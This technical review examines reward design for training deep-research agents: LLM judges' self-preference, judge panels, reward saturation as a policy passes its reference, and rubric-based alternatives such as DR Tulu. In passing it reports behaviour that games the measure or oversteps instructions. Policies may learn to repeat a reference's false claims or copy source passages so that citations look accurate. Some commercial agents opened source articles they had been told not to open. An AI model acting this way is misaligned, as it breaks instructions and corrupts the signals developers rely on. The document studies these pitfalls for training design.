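It can also be hard to tell which models are related. In the captioning study, models from different developers that were built on Qwen tended to favour one another. Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favoured each other. The researchers suggest that shared training data or similar methods could be responsible, but the companies don't disclose enough to check.

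Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose estimating a judge's family preference and subtracting it from the scores. This makes sense for a leaderboard, but not for a group of rollouts from one policy, because subtracting the same amount from every rollout leaves the advantages unchanged. To help in training, the correction would have to vary with how much each rollout resembles the output of the judge's family, which is much harder to measure.

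A panel of judges from several families is more promising, because their preferences differ. Suppose one of four judges adds 0.4 to a rollout's score for resemblance to the judge's own family. Averaging the four scores reduces that bonus to 0.1, which can still decide the order of two equally good rollouts but can no longer outweigh a quality difference of 0.2.

Panels help less when the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge has the same amount of error and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, a panel of n judges reduces random error as much as

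n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.6 judges. Awuni and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which correlated errors reduced the effective diversity of evaluation panels.

In the captioning study, a panel of five models, with weights chosen using human ratings, removed most of the favouritism. The five models' preferences for their own captions had ranged from 1.05 to 3.03, but the panel's scores for those same captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67. The panel agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did on one dataset and slightly worse on another. However, a badly chosen panel can increase favouritism. Combining GPT-4o with only InternVL2.5-8B, the most self-preferring model in the study, raised favouritism from 1.08 for GPT-4o alone to 1.31.

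The mix of model families on a judging panel also affects text comparisons. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The result (a win or a tie) differed in 18.5% of pairs. This figure measures disagreement rather than error, because the balanced panel can also be wrong. A developer who adds whichever judges are available may therefore change many rewards without making them more accurate.

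At the prices Du and colleagues reported in 2025, judging 256 rollouts would cost about $33 with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, about $44 with o4-mini added, and about $164 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added as well. The two-judge panel is cheap enough to use throughout training. A developer who wants a third model family could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score only a sample of the rollouts, and look for reports whose rank depends on the judge.

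## What happens to the signal when the policy catches up with the reference?

A policy can improve until it reaches parity, where the judge rates its reports and the reference equally. What the policy can still learn from the anchor then depends on the reward. A matching reward can keep rising until the reports contain everything the rubric asks for. A pairwise reward is most informative at parity and becomes less informative as the policy surpasses the reference. A RACE score can rise above 50, but the top of the judge's scale limits how far.

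### Matching rewards stop at full agreement

Suppose a rubric drawn from the Horn & Hardart reference has 20 items of equal weight, and each of the eight rollouts in a group has the same independent chance of satisfying each item. At 95%, all eight get full marks in fewer than one group in 3,000. At 99%, it happens in 20% of groups, and at 99.9% in 85%. Every advantage in those groups is zero, and a better report can't score any higher.

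Current systems seem far from this limit. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the best of four systems satisfied about 51% of the expert-derived items on DeepResearch Bench II. A model-written reference may be easier to match, but a policy's reports can be as good as the reference without agreeing with it. For example, the two reports on the temperance movement in *DRBench Pro* had similar scores even though they covered very different parts of the subject.

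The policy reaches the limit sooner if the reference contains mistakes. If 4 of the 20 items are false, a policy that reliably makes the 16 true claims can gain more reward only by repeating the false ones. If seven rollouts avoid the errors and one repeats a single error, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Earlier in training, differences in how many true claims the rollouts made would have outweighed most of this effect.

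*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, that a policy satisfies easy criteria long before hard ones. The method estimates how far the stronger rollouts already satisfy each criterion, as a number P from 0 to 1, and multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)². A criterion with P = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, and one with P = 0.5 keeps 25%, before the method rescales the weights to their original total. It beat the best fixed weighting on six benchmarks at three model sizes, by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points. The tests covered general and scientific questions rather than research reports, and the judge compared rollouts with each other.

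If the reference contains errors, the same method could do serious harm, because an item that few rollouts satisfy may be false rather than hard. Suppose the Horn & Hardart rollouts satisfy each true item 90% of the time and each false item 25% of the time. The four false items' share of the total weight would rise from 20% to 93%.

### Pairwise rewards fade on both sides of parity

Let p be the chance that a rollout beats the reference. If there are no ties and the eight results are independent, the chance that all eight rollouts get the same reward is

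p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Win rate | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 70% or 30% | 6% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% |

A reference that the policy almost always beats is as uninformative as one it almost never beats. Sampling more rollouts helps, but at a 95% win rate, a group of 32 still gives no training signal 19% of the time, and it requires four times as many reports as a group of 8.

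The groups that do produce an update become less reliable too. At a 95% win rate, another 28% of groups contain exactly one loss. The losing report gets an advantage of −2.65 and each winner gets +0.38, so the update depends almost entirely on one decision by the judge. If the policy's reports were always better but the judge erred in one comparison out of twenty, the win rate would also be 95%, and the policy would learn only noise.

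An average win rate can hide how many groups have identical rewards and so provide no training signal. A policy that wins 95% of the time on half of the questions and 5% on the other half averages 50%, yet 66% of its groups provide no signal. Developers can check whether the anchors still work by counting the groups with identical rewards for each question.

### How high can a RACE score go?

A perfect report has a total of 10 under RACE, so if the reference's total is S_ref, the highest possible score is

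10 / (10 + S_ref).

| Total for the reference | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 58.8 |
| 7.5 | 57.1 |
| 8.0 | 55.6 |
| 8.5 | 54.1 |
| 9.0 | 52.6 |

This limit can move because the reference's total can change from one comparison to the next. If a strong report lowers that total from 8 to 7, the limit rises from 55.6 to 58.8.

Published scores give a rough idea of how highly the benchmark's current judge, GPT-5.5, rates the references. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces the leaderboard of 14 September 2026, on which the top system scored 55.99 overall and the second-place system scored 57.08 for insight. Even if the second-place system got a perfect 10 for insight on every task, the references could average only about 7.5 on that dimension. The true average is probably lower, because real reports are unlikely to get 10 every time.

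In training, the policy is more likely to run into crowding near the top of the scale than to reach the limit. When most rollouts earn nines and tens, the judge can barely separate a good report from a better one, and ties become common. The division also makes later improvements add less to the score. Against a reference at 8, going from 5 to 6 adds 0.044, but going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.026. Group normalisation corrects for this when RACE is the whole reward. If the developer adds fixed penalties for formatting, as MindDR does, those penalties count for more relative to the writing as the policy improves.

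### Have the newest systems worn out the references?

DeepResearch Bench still uses its references from April 2025, and systems now score well above them. The last column of the table converts each score into the ratio of the system's total to the reference's, score / (100 − score).

| System | Published | Score | Ratio to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | June 2025 | 48.88 | 0.96 |
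| WebWeaver | ICLR 2026 | 50.80 | 1.03 |
| ChatGPT's research agent | September 2026 | 54.95 | 1.22 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | September 2026 | 55.25 | 1.23 |

The score of 50.80 comes from *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan et al., 2026), a system in which one agent revises an outline while it searches and another writes the report section by section. The paper presents the result as outperforming the reference answers. The margin is about 3%, or a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale if the references average 8.

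GPT-5.5 judged only the last two systems, so part of the rise could come from the change of judge. Older agents score slightly higher on the leaderboard that uses GPT-5.5 than in the published version of the benchmark. Gemini's original agent went from 49.71 to 49.98, OpenAI's from 46.45 to 47.84, and Perplexity's from 40.46 to 43.05. If the leaderboard rescored the same reports, the new judge added between 0.3 and 2.6 points, with the smallest increase for the agent closest to 50. That is too little to explain most of the rise to 55.25, although the new judge may score reports above parity differently.

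LongCat leads ChatGPT's agent by only 0.30 points, and the Meituan team says its comparisons don't establish statistical significance. The two systems could be about equally good, or the references could be too weak to show which is better. Three comparisons from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* help distinguish between these explanations.

The references still separate the four systems in the report, though their scores all fall between 50.21 and 55.25. The same systems spread across almost 15 points on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark that uses expert-written criteria and no reference report. The RACE range is narrow because RACE's division compresses the differences. If the references average 7.5, the four systems' totals run from about 7.6 to 9.3, or 17% of the judge's scale. The gap of 0.30 is only about a tenth of a point on that scale.

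The two leading systems also have different strengths. LongCat leads by 0.80 on comprehensiveness and 0.66 on insight but trails by 1.55 on readability, which is partly why its overall lead is small. All four systems score between 49.28 and 51.51 on readability, so the old references still closely match current systems on that dimension, even though three of the four have clearly passed them on insight.

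Meituan also tested three versions of its own system. The first upgrade replaced a simple search-and-write procedure with the full workflow, and the second replaced the model.

| Version | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, simple procedure | 47.65 | 33.13 | 60.33 |
| Old model, full workflow | 53.58 | 48.68 | 71.90 |
| New model, full workflow | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |

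The system scored above parity with the references both before and after the second upgrade. If the references no longer helped the judge tell better reports from worse ones at that level, the gain should have shrunk more on DeepResearch Bench than on the two benchmarks that don't show the judge a reference report. The second upgrade's gain was 28% of the first's on DeepResearch Bench, 17% on DeepResearch Bench II and 69% on ResearchRubrics. Because the gain shrank even more on DeepResearch Bench II, there is no consistent sign that the references had stopped helping. The near-tie with ChatGPT's agent is therefore more likely to reflect similar overall quality, as this judge measures it, than a problem with the references. However, rollouts from one policy differ much less than these versions do, so the references could stop helping sooner in training than on the leaderboard.

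Whether a policy has passed the reference can depend on the judge. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter research agent. One checkpoint scored 52.28 on DeepResearch Bench under the judge that had supplied the training rewards, but 38.71 under a judge not used in its training. The first judge thus rated its reports about 10% better than the references, and the second rated them 37% worse. Another checkpoint trailed this one by six points under the first judge but led it by more than four under the second.

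With further training, one version of this small agent reached 55.34 under the original judge, slightly above LongCat's 55.25 under GPT-5.5. The two systems are unlikely to write equally good reports. A score above 50 therefore means little unless we know which judge gave it and whether the policy was trained on that judge's rewards.

### How Writing-RL raises the bar

The most detailed experiments on a policy catching up with its references come from general writing. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B models that had already learned to write long texts by imitation.

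For each writing task, the researchers collected one answer each from the initial policy, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A model trained to evaluate writing scored each answer separately. The researchers then discarded tasks on which all the other models did badly and kept those where the best answer outscored the policy's by the most. This left 1,500 tasks from each of two datasets.

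The five answers to each task became its references, in order of their scores. Training then follows these steps:

1. Every task starts with its weakest reference, which is about as good as the policy's own early answers.
2. The policy writes an answer, and Qwen-Plus compares it with the task's current reference.
3. The policy updates on the reward from that comparison.
4. If the answer won, the task moves on to the next stronger reference. Otherwise it keeps the same one.

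The difficulty therefore rises separately for each task and never falls. By a rough calculation, most tasks may not reach their strongest reference. A run of about 400 updates with 32 tasks each gives 12,800 attempts, or just over four per task if the run uses all 3,000 tasks. A task needs at least five attempts to use the fifth reference, because it must first win four times.

The researchers compared this schedule with two alternatives. In one, the model trained on references mixed in no particular order. In the other, the researchers split the data in advance into an easier and a harder part. The table shows the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three writing benchmarks.

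| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.17 ± 0.10 |
| No schedule | 83.41 ± 0.23 |
| Static schedule | 83.83 ± 0.54 |
| Dynamic schedule | 84.49 ± 0.37 |

Training without a schedule added 1.24 points, and the dynamic schedule added another 1.08. The ranges for the static and dynamic schedules overlap, so the evidence that a schedule should respond to the policy's progress is weaker than the evidence for having a schedule at all. Even the benefit of having a schedule isn't certain, because the ranges appear to cover repeated evaluations of a trained model, and separate training runs would probably vary more.

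A developer who wants to use the schedule with GRPO should also change the rule for moving a task to a harder reference. The published algorithm requires one win from one answer. In a group of eight rollouts that each have a 20% chance of winning, at least one will win 83% of the time, so the task would move up long before the policy was ready. Requiring five wins out of eight would reduce that figure to 1%, while a task with an 80% win rate would still move up 94% of the time.

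### Is a weak reference worse than a strong one?

Lei and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against different sets of fixed references and tested it on WritingBench, one of the three benchmarks.

| Writer of the references | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The initial policy itself | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
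| Best answer available for each task | 82.51 |

The paper concludes that weak references saturate quickly and halt progress once the policy wins easily. The scores show little harm from this. The policy gained 3.09 points from competing with its own earlier answers, only 0.18 less than from competing with Qwen-Plus. The reported spread for the Qwen-Plus result is ±0.23 over three evaluations of the same model, so the difference could easily be chance. The self-generated references also did better than those from DeepSeek-R1, the opposite of what we would expect from the saturation claim if R1 wrote the stronger answers.

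This was also not a clear contrast between weak and strong references, because Qwen-Plus itself scores 77.62 on WritingBench, below the policy's 83.71 before reinforcement learning. The signal may still have saturated late in training, as the arithmetic suggests it would, but after the policy had made most of the gains it could.

The harm from overly strong references is much clearer. Training against the best available answers left the model 4.47 points below the Qwen-Plus version and 1.20 points below where it started. Task selection probably contributed, because it kept the tasks with the largest gap between the policy and the best answer. That gap averaged about 9 points on a 100-point scale in the selected tasks. The policy's answer also always appeared second, which put it at a disadvantage.

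Win rates of 5% and 95% are equally uninformative in a single group, but their effects differ over a whole run. A policy that starts level with its reference learns a lot on its way to 95%, while one that starts at 5% may never learn enough to win more often. Still, a lack of signal should have left the model near 83.71, so it doesn't explain why the model got worse. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to unstable training when positive rewards are rare. Some of those rare wins may also have been the judge's mistakes, in which case training reinforced the policy's worse answers.

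For a research agent, this suggests that the report from the strongest available system may be a poor first anchor under a pairwise reward. This is less of a problem under RACE, which can still rank eight rollouts that all score below the reference.

### How a policy can surpass its anchor

A policy can outscore the model that wrote its references, and the clearest evidence comes from self-generated references. The model that wrote them scored 83.71, and the policy trained against them reached 86.80. Training the same model to imitate the highest-quality references brought it to only 84.23.

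The policy can surpass the reference because it isn't trained to reproduce it. Some of its rollouts will be better than the reference in some respect. One rollout on Horn & Hardart, for example, might find the company's records and use them to correct the usual story of its decline. If the judge prefers that report, the update makes similar searches and arguments more likely, so later rollouts start from a higher level. The policy can keep improving without a report better than its own best attempts, as long as the judge can recognise those attempts.

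Suppose half of the rollouts are truly better than the reference and half are worse, and the judge is right with probability c. The better reports earn c on average and the worse ones 1 − c, so the difference between them is 2c − 1. A judge that is right 75% of the time gives a difference of 0.5. At 55%, the difference is 0.1, and learning becomes slow and noisy. Below 50%, the policy learns to write worse reports.

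This probability is likely to fall as the policy improves. Early on, a bad rollout may miss half of the question, which any competent judge can see. Later, one report may be better because the policy read an archive correctly, and a judge that doesn't search can't check that. The reference also helps less once every rollout covers its material, because the remaining differences concern facts and arguments it doesn't contain. The judge then has to assess those additions much as if it had no reference.

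Du and colleagues tested removing the reference, but all four agents scored below parity on the full benchmark, so the test can't show whether this happens. Repeating it with reports that score 55 would show whether the old references still help.

Once a policy has surpassed its reference, a better judge may therefore help it more than a better reference would. When Lei and colleagues compared possible judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people 82% of the time and Qwen-Plus 75%. By the formula, switching from Qwen-Plus to Claude would raise the difference in reward from 0.50 to 0.64. Claude cost 7.5 times as much per input token and 12.5 times as much per output token, so a developer might save it for the later part of training.

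### Replacing the anchor

When the policy wins too often, the developer can also replace the reference with a stronger one. Under a pairwise reward, if the new reference reduces the win rate from 95% to 50%, the share of groups that provide no training signal falls from 66% to under 1%. Under RACE, a stronger reference lowers the maximum score, and its direct effect on the advantages through the formula is very small. It helps only if it gives the judge something new to compare.

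Replacing references means paying for new reports, and it also makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. Suppose the policy's reports have a total score of 8. Against an old reference at 7, the RACE score is 53.3, and against a new one at 9 it is 47.1. The RACE score drops by about six points although the policy hasn't changed. Writing-RL's schedule has the same effect on a smaller scale, since a steady win rate can mean that the policy has stopped improving or that it is improving as fast as its references.

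A developer can avoid this confusion by training with new references but measuring progress on a separate set of questions that keeps the original references and judge. The developer could also score some saved reports against both the old and new references. At the price Du and colleagues paid for Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 100 reports against the new references would cost about $13.

Predicting the policy's win rate against a new reference from win rates against the old one requires a model of how preferences combine. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard one, assumes that each text has a strength and that the odds of a win equal the ratio of the two strengths. If the policy beats the old reference 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) and the new reference beats the old one 90% of the time (9 to 1), the policy should beat the new reference with odds of 19 to 9, or 68% of the time. This prediction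 fails when the judge's preferences are circular, and language-model judges do sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Using several anchors at once

A developer can also compare each rollout with several references and count the wins, instead of replacing the reference. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general chat and reasoning tasks. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model compared each response with eight anchors. The reward was 0.1 for each anchor beaten, so it could take nine values from 0 to 0.8.

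On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, this raised the policy's score to 35.8%. The score was 31.4% when the reward was the same reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response was better than a single reference. This comparison changes more than the number of anchors, because the single reference came from the current policy and the eight anchors came from a fixed earlier one. In a further experiment that varied only the number of anchors, eight or sixteen gave a substantial gain, adding more helped little, and using 256 sometimes lowered performance slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that large sets contain too many similar anchors.

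The paper presents anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but in its main experiments they increase it. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair of responses takes 28. Anchors save judge calls only when there are few anchors or many rollouts.

All of the anchors in the experiment came from the same model, so it doesn't test a mixture of strengths. A simple calculation suggests that a mixture would help more. The table assumes that every comparison is independent and that a group of eight rollouts gives no training signal when all eight beat the same number of anchors.

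| Anchors | Chance of beating each | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 66% |
| Four of equal strength | 95% | 19% |
| Four of different strength | 95%, 75%, 50% and 20% | 0.2% |

The 19% figure is too optimistic. If the policy is clearly better than all four anchors, the few losses that separate its rollouts may be the judge's mistakes, and the update would reinforce noise. With a mixture of weak and strong anchors, at least one stays close to the policy's level, where a win or loss is more likely to reflect a real difference in quality. The weak anchors matter early in training and the strong ones later, so the developer can use the same set for the whole run instead of guessing when to switch. This also keeps the rewards comparable.

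With eight rollouts, the mixture takes 32 comparisons per question, four times as many as Writing-RL, which uses the same kind of references one at a time. If the developer can run only eight comparisons per question, moving from weaker to stronger references is the better-tested choice.

Wang and colleagues argue in general for fixed anchors. If the anchors come from the current policy, they improve with it, and the same response can get a lower reward later in training. Their proof adds a term for this drift to the gradient, the quantity that determines each update. But standard GRPO doesn't differentiate through the judge's reward, and it compares rollouts only with others in the same group, which can all be scored against the same anchors. A change in the anchors between updates therefore does less damage than the proof implies. The argument applies more strongly to PPO, which trains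 a second model to predict the reward and has to correct that model's predictions whenever the anchors change.

Comparing rollouts with one another instead of with an anchor keeps the average win rate at 50% however good the policy becomes. But, as Yang and colleagues point out, the reward curve then can't show whether training has converged.

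## Which changes keep references cheap and reduce their faults?

The table compares four ways developers can reduce the faults of model-written references without paying experts to write every report. Most of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks, and no published experiment appears to have trained the same research agent once with a plain model-written anchor and once with one of these changes.

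| Change | Extra cost | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts correct the model's draft | At least 30 to 60 minutes of expert time per reference | False statements that the expert notices | The draft's framing and omissions |
| Criteria come from expert reports | About three hours of expert review per task | Facts a model invented, and its choice of what matters | Low marks for good answers that differ from the expert's |
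| Criteria come from source documents | Searches and model calls | Facts without a source | Errors that sources copy from each other |
| The judge uses the reference only for analysis | Several judge calls per rollout instead of one | The reference's facts as a standard for the policy's facts | The judge's taste in analysis |

### Experts correct the draft

Correcting a report should take less time than writing one, but none of the projects described so far timed experts on both tasks. We can still estimate a minimum cost from reading time. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough reading takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the professionals in *GDPval* cost about $42 an hour on average. At roughly $40 an hour, reading alone, before any corrections, would cost $20 to $40 per reference, or $20,000 to $40,000 for 1,000 references. That is far less than the $174,810 for human work at the median task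 cost, but about 9 to 19 times the price of the o3 drafts.

The expert won't catch every mistake and may delete true claims. In *DeepFact*, specialists judged difficult claims with 60.8% accuracy. Suppose an editor has that accuracy on both true and false claims, and deletes every claim that looks wrong from a reference with 16 true claims and 4 false ones. On average, the editor would delete about six true claims and two false ones. A real editor should do better, but the example is a good reason to require a source for every correction.

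The draft's framing is harder to fix. *DeepResearch Bench II* warns that using experts only to review what a model wrote "may introduce anchoring bias", the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to whatever they saw first, but it doesn't measure the effect. If the Horn & Hardart draft blames fast food for the chain's decline, an expert may correct the dates without asking whether the argument is right. To reduce this risk, the developer could ask the expert to list the essential points before opening the draft.

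Even thorough reviewers can be better at catching bad material than at noticing what is missing. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks, each with a checklist written by GPT-5. Experts labelled each checklist item as appropriate, not appropriate, valid but not necessary, or in need of modification. A second group reviewed the labels, and a third resolved conflicts. None of the labels records that an item is missing, although the third group could refine the checklists. The benchmark took more than 1,500 hours of human work, about 15 per task, including user interviews and writing the questions.

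### Criteria from expert reports

In *DeepResearch Bench II*, an article by specialists replaces the model-written reference. Li and colleagues looked for open-access reviews and reports on the subjects covered by DeepResearch Bench. Experts typically spend weeks or months on such articles. The researchers kept 132 that had suitable licences, required real synthesis and didn't depend on laboratory experiments. They then turned each article into a research task and a rubric in four steps:

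1. A language model reads the article and writes the task and the rubric items.
2. A judge applies the items to the article itself. If the article satisfies fewer than 90% of the items on recall or on analysis, the model starts again, because it has probably invented some of them.
3. Annotators remove redundant or illogical items and clarify the wording.
4. Specialists check that each item is important, agrees with the article and relies on public information. They also look for important points that the model left out.

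The second step can't replace the human review, since a set of 40 recall items could pass even if the article didn't support four of them. Each of the 9,430 finished items states the answer it requires. For example, an item may require the report to attribute the loss of labour in small cities to a mismatch in job structure. An item that only asked for reasons would break the benchmark's rules, because a judge that doesn't know the subject would accept any plausible reason. A report with a different but sound explanation still loses marks, as Report B does.

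The researchers tested the judge on ten reports that people had already marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 91.75% of the items, compared with 88.36% for GPT-5. Gemini cost $0.25 per task with 50 items in each call. With five items per call, the cost rose to $0.83 and agreement fell slightly.

The table shows scores for five commercial systems. The first four columns come from the original study, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The last column shows the leaderboard totals that the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

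| System | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total | Total under GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 39.98 | 49.85 | 89.16 | 45.40 | 43.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 39.09 | 48.94 | 91.85 | 44.60 | 41.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 34.91 | 51.91 | 90.24 | 41.98 | 39.98 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 34.83 | 49.43 | 83.51 | 40.99 | 37.36 |
| Perplexity Research | 33.05 | 44.47 | 79.34 | 38.58 | 33.65 |

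Most systems already satisfy the presentation items, so a strong policy would learn little from them. Recall has the most room for improvement. Both judges, one from Google and one from OpenAI, rank the five systems in the same order. The newer scores also leave out PDF-only reports and images, so the change of judge isn't the only reason the totals fell.

A policy rewarded with such a rubric can search for the source article and copy it. Li and colleagues told the commercial agents not to open the articles, but some did anyway. A developer training its own agent can block the articles in the search tool, as Li and colleagues recommend.

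Review is also expensive. Three hours at $40 an hour comes to $120 per task, or $120,000 for 1,000 tasks, which is about two-thirds of what human work would cost at the median price per task. The developer also needs an expert report on every subject. Some subjects, such as Horn & Hardart's place in American culture, may have no open-access review, so the training set would lean towards those that specialists have already surveyed.

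### Criteria from source documents

To train its LongCat models, Meituan wrote research questions and rubrics based on either licensed review articles or fixed collections of facts, excerpts and links from several sources. Each factual criterion needs supporting evidence, and each analytical criterion has to describe a comparison or inference that the evidence justifies.

For rubrics built from an article, an automatic check then tests whether an agent could find each fact elsewhere. It searches the web, removes the original article from the results, opens the remaining pages and checks whether they support the whole criterion. Criteria with full support are marked KEEP, those with partial support REVISE, and those with no support DROP. The task passes only when every remaining criterion is marked KEEP. Further checks look for duplicate criteria, questions that reveal the answer and facts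 from outside the stated period.

Suppose an item in the Horn & Hardart rubric requires the number of restaurants at the chain's peak. If another page gives the figure, the item stays. If a page confirms the number but not that it was the peak, the item needs to be revised. If the model misread the article and no page agrees, the item is removed.

This check should remove most invented facts, but it can't detect an error that websites have copied from each other, because each copy looks like support. It also drops true facts that the search finds in only one place. For example, if the source article took a detail about the radio sponsorship from the company's records, and it survives nowhere else, the check may find no other page and delete it. The check could therefore strengthen references' existing bias towards widely repeated material.

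The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* acknowledges that the search is limited and can't prove that a fact is unavailable. It also says that the system's scores don't isolate the effect of the data pipeline, so although the check is sensible, we don't know how much it improved the trained model.

Some benchmark evidence suggests that criteria from documents agree with experts. *DRBench Pro* scores reports using lists of facts and relations, and these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.83 with expert ratings of breadth, depth and overall quality. The experts rated 72 reports from six agents on 12 questions, and reports from different agents are easier to rank than rollouts from one policy.

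### Rubrics that change with the policy

A fixed rubric can't give credit for evidence found after it was written. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *DR Tulu* by adding criteria throughout training. They first trained their 8-billion-parameter research agent on 16,000 examples of GPT-5 doing research and answering questions, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 9,000 questions.

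Before this second stage, a program searches the web for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes initial criteria that stay in use for the whole run. At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the current rollouts and their search results and adds more criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant new facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying long passages from a source to make the citations look accurate.

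GPT-4.1-mini judges whether a report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is a weighted average, as in the earlier rubric formula, except that negative criteria subtract points and only positive weights count in the denominator.

For example, a rubric might have positive criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points and a penalty of 1 point for copying. A report that fully satisfies the first, partly satisfies the second, misses the third and copies a source scores (3 + 1 + 0 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Without the copying, it would score 0.67.

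To keep the rubric short, the method deletes added criteria on which every rollout gets the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps only the highest-ranked. A criterion that four of eight rollouts satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single rollout satisfies has 0.33. Dropping criteria that no longer separate the rollouts slows saturation.

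The table compares the agent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Average | 53.9 | 65.6 |

These results come from training research agents, so they are more relevant than most of the evidence on references. They show that an agent can improve a lot without a judge that compares its reports with a reference report. Its score rose by 6.4 points even on DeepResearch Bench, which does compare reports with a reference. But references still had some role in training, because the initial criteria for about 4,000 questions came from the dataset used in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a model wrote the rubrics with access to short reference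 answers. The gains in the table also come from the whole reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how much changing the rubrics helped.

### How a model's errors return through the criteria

Removing the reference report still leaves the reward dependent on a strong model if one similar to the report's writer now writes the criteria. Suppose one Horn & Hardart rollout gives a wrong date for the first radio programme and cites a web page with the same mistake. GPT-4.1 could treat the date as a useful discovery and add it as a positive criterion, which would reward later rollouts for repeating it.

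Ranking criteria by standard deviation can make this worse, much as Focal Reward's weights could. At the rates in that example (90% for a true criterion and 25% for a false one), the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.43, so the false criterion ranks higher. GPT-4.1 might detect the mistake using the search results, but only if they include a page with the correct date.

A judge's preference for its own model family can also return. In the training by Shao and colleagues, OpenAI systems wrote the examples, wrote the criteria and judged the rollouts. If the judge favours OpenAI's style, it could give higher rewards to rollouts that keep more of what the policy learned from GPT-5.

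In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, a strong model wrote both the research tasks and their rubrics, and another model checked that they were consistent. This check can miss false criteria, because a criterion can be consistent with its task and still be wrong. To save money, the developers then trained a smaller judge to copy a strong model's scores and explanations. Mistakes could therefore enter through both the criteria and the scores.

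The same report found that judges agreed less with each other and with experts when they could mark a criterion as "partially satisfied", a source of noise that costs nothing to remove. The developers therefore gave no credit for partly meeting a positive criterion and the full penalty for partly meeting a negative one. *DRBench Pro* also found, in 3,695 judgments from 12 reports, that all three judge models agreed better with human-reviewed labels when they had two options instead of three. A developer who uses DR Tulu's method could easily test it without half marks.

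### A reference for the analysis only

A reference is most useful where there is no fact to check. Wang and colleagues scored reports on six qualities and used a reference only for depth of analysis. The table shows how each method worked and how often it agreed with people. The figure for citation accuracy comes from Wang and colleagues' conference slides.

| Quality | Method | Agreement with people |
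|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the question | Checklist for each task | 100.0% |
| Presentation | Checklist of ten common errors | 98.3% |
| Depth of analysis | Comparison with a reference report | 92.5% |
| Citation accuracy | An agent opens the cited pages | 87.1% |
| Claims have citations | Count of missing or misplaced citations | 85.9% |
| Consistency | Count of contradictions | 82.0% |

The final scores are averages from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, except for citation accuracy. The perfect result for coverage comes from a lenient measure, which counts a preference for either judge's assessment or for both. When the researchers asked strong judges for a single rating instead, agreement was below 60% for every quality they tried. The judges tended to form a good overall impression and then miss individual errors.

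For depth, each judge scores both reports from 1 to 5 on each of five aspects of the analysis, such as causal reasoning, trade-offs and criticism of the evidence. It scores them twice, with their order swapped, and the method averages the results. Totals within one point of each other count as a tie. The 92.5% agreement isn't comparable with RACE's 71.33%, because the reports and the measure of agreement were different.

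The references came from Open Deep Research, an open-source system that ran on GPT-5. On market analysis tasks, its reports averaged 91.9 citation errors, including 68.4 cases in which a source didn't support the claim. One claim can count as several errors, but a report with good analysis may still be a poor standard for facts. A separate citation check compares the policy's claims with the cited pages, so errors in the reference can't affect that part of the score. An invented figure can still affect the depth score if it makes the reference's argument look stronger.

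The depth scores also show that longer reports aren't always better. Gemini Deep Research and o3 Deep Research wrote much longer reports than most other systems, but Gemini's beat the reference on depth 55.2% of the time and o3's only 13.3%. DeerFlow+ had the highest win rate, 63.3%, with shorter reports. Some of the extra length came from links, since o3's reports listed the same links twice and some systems included very long web addresses. A developer should therefore remove links before using length to study a policy's behavior.

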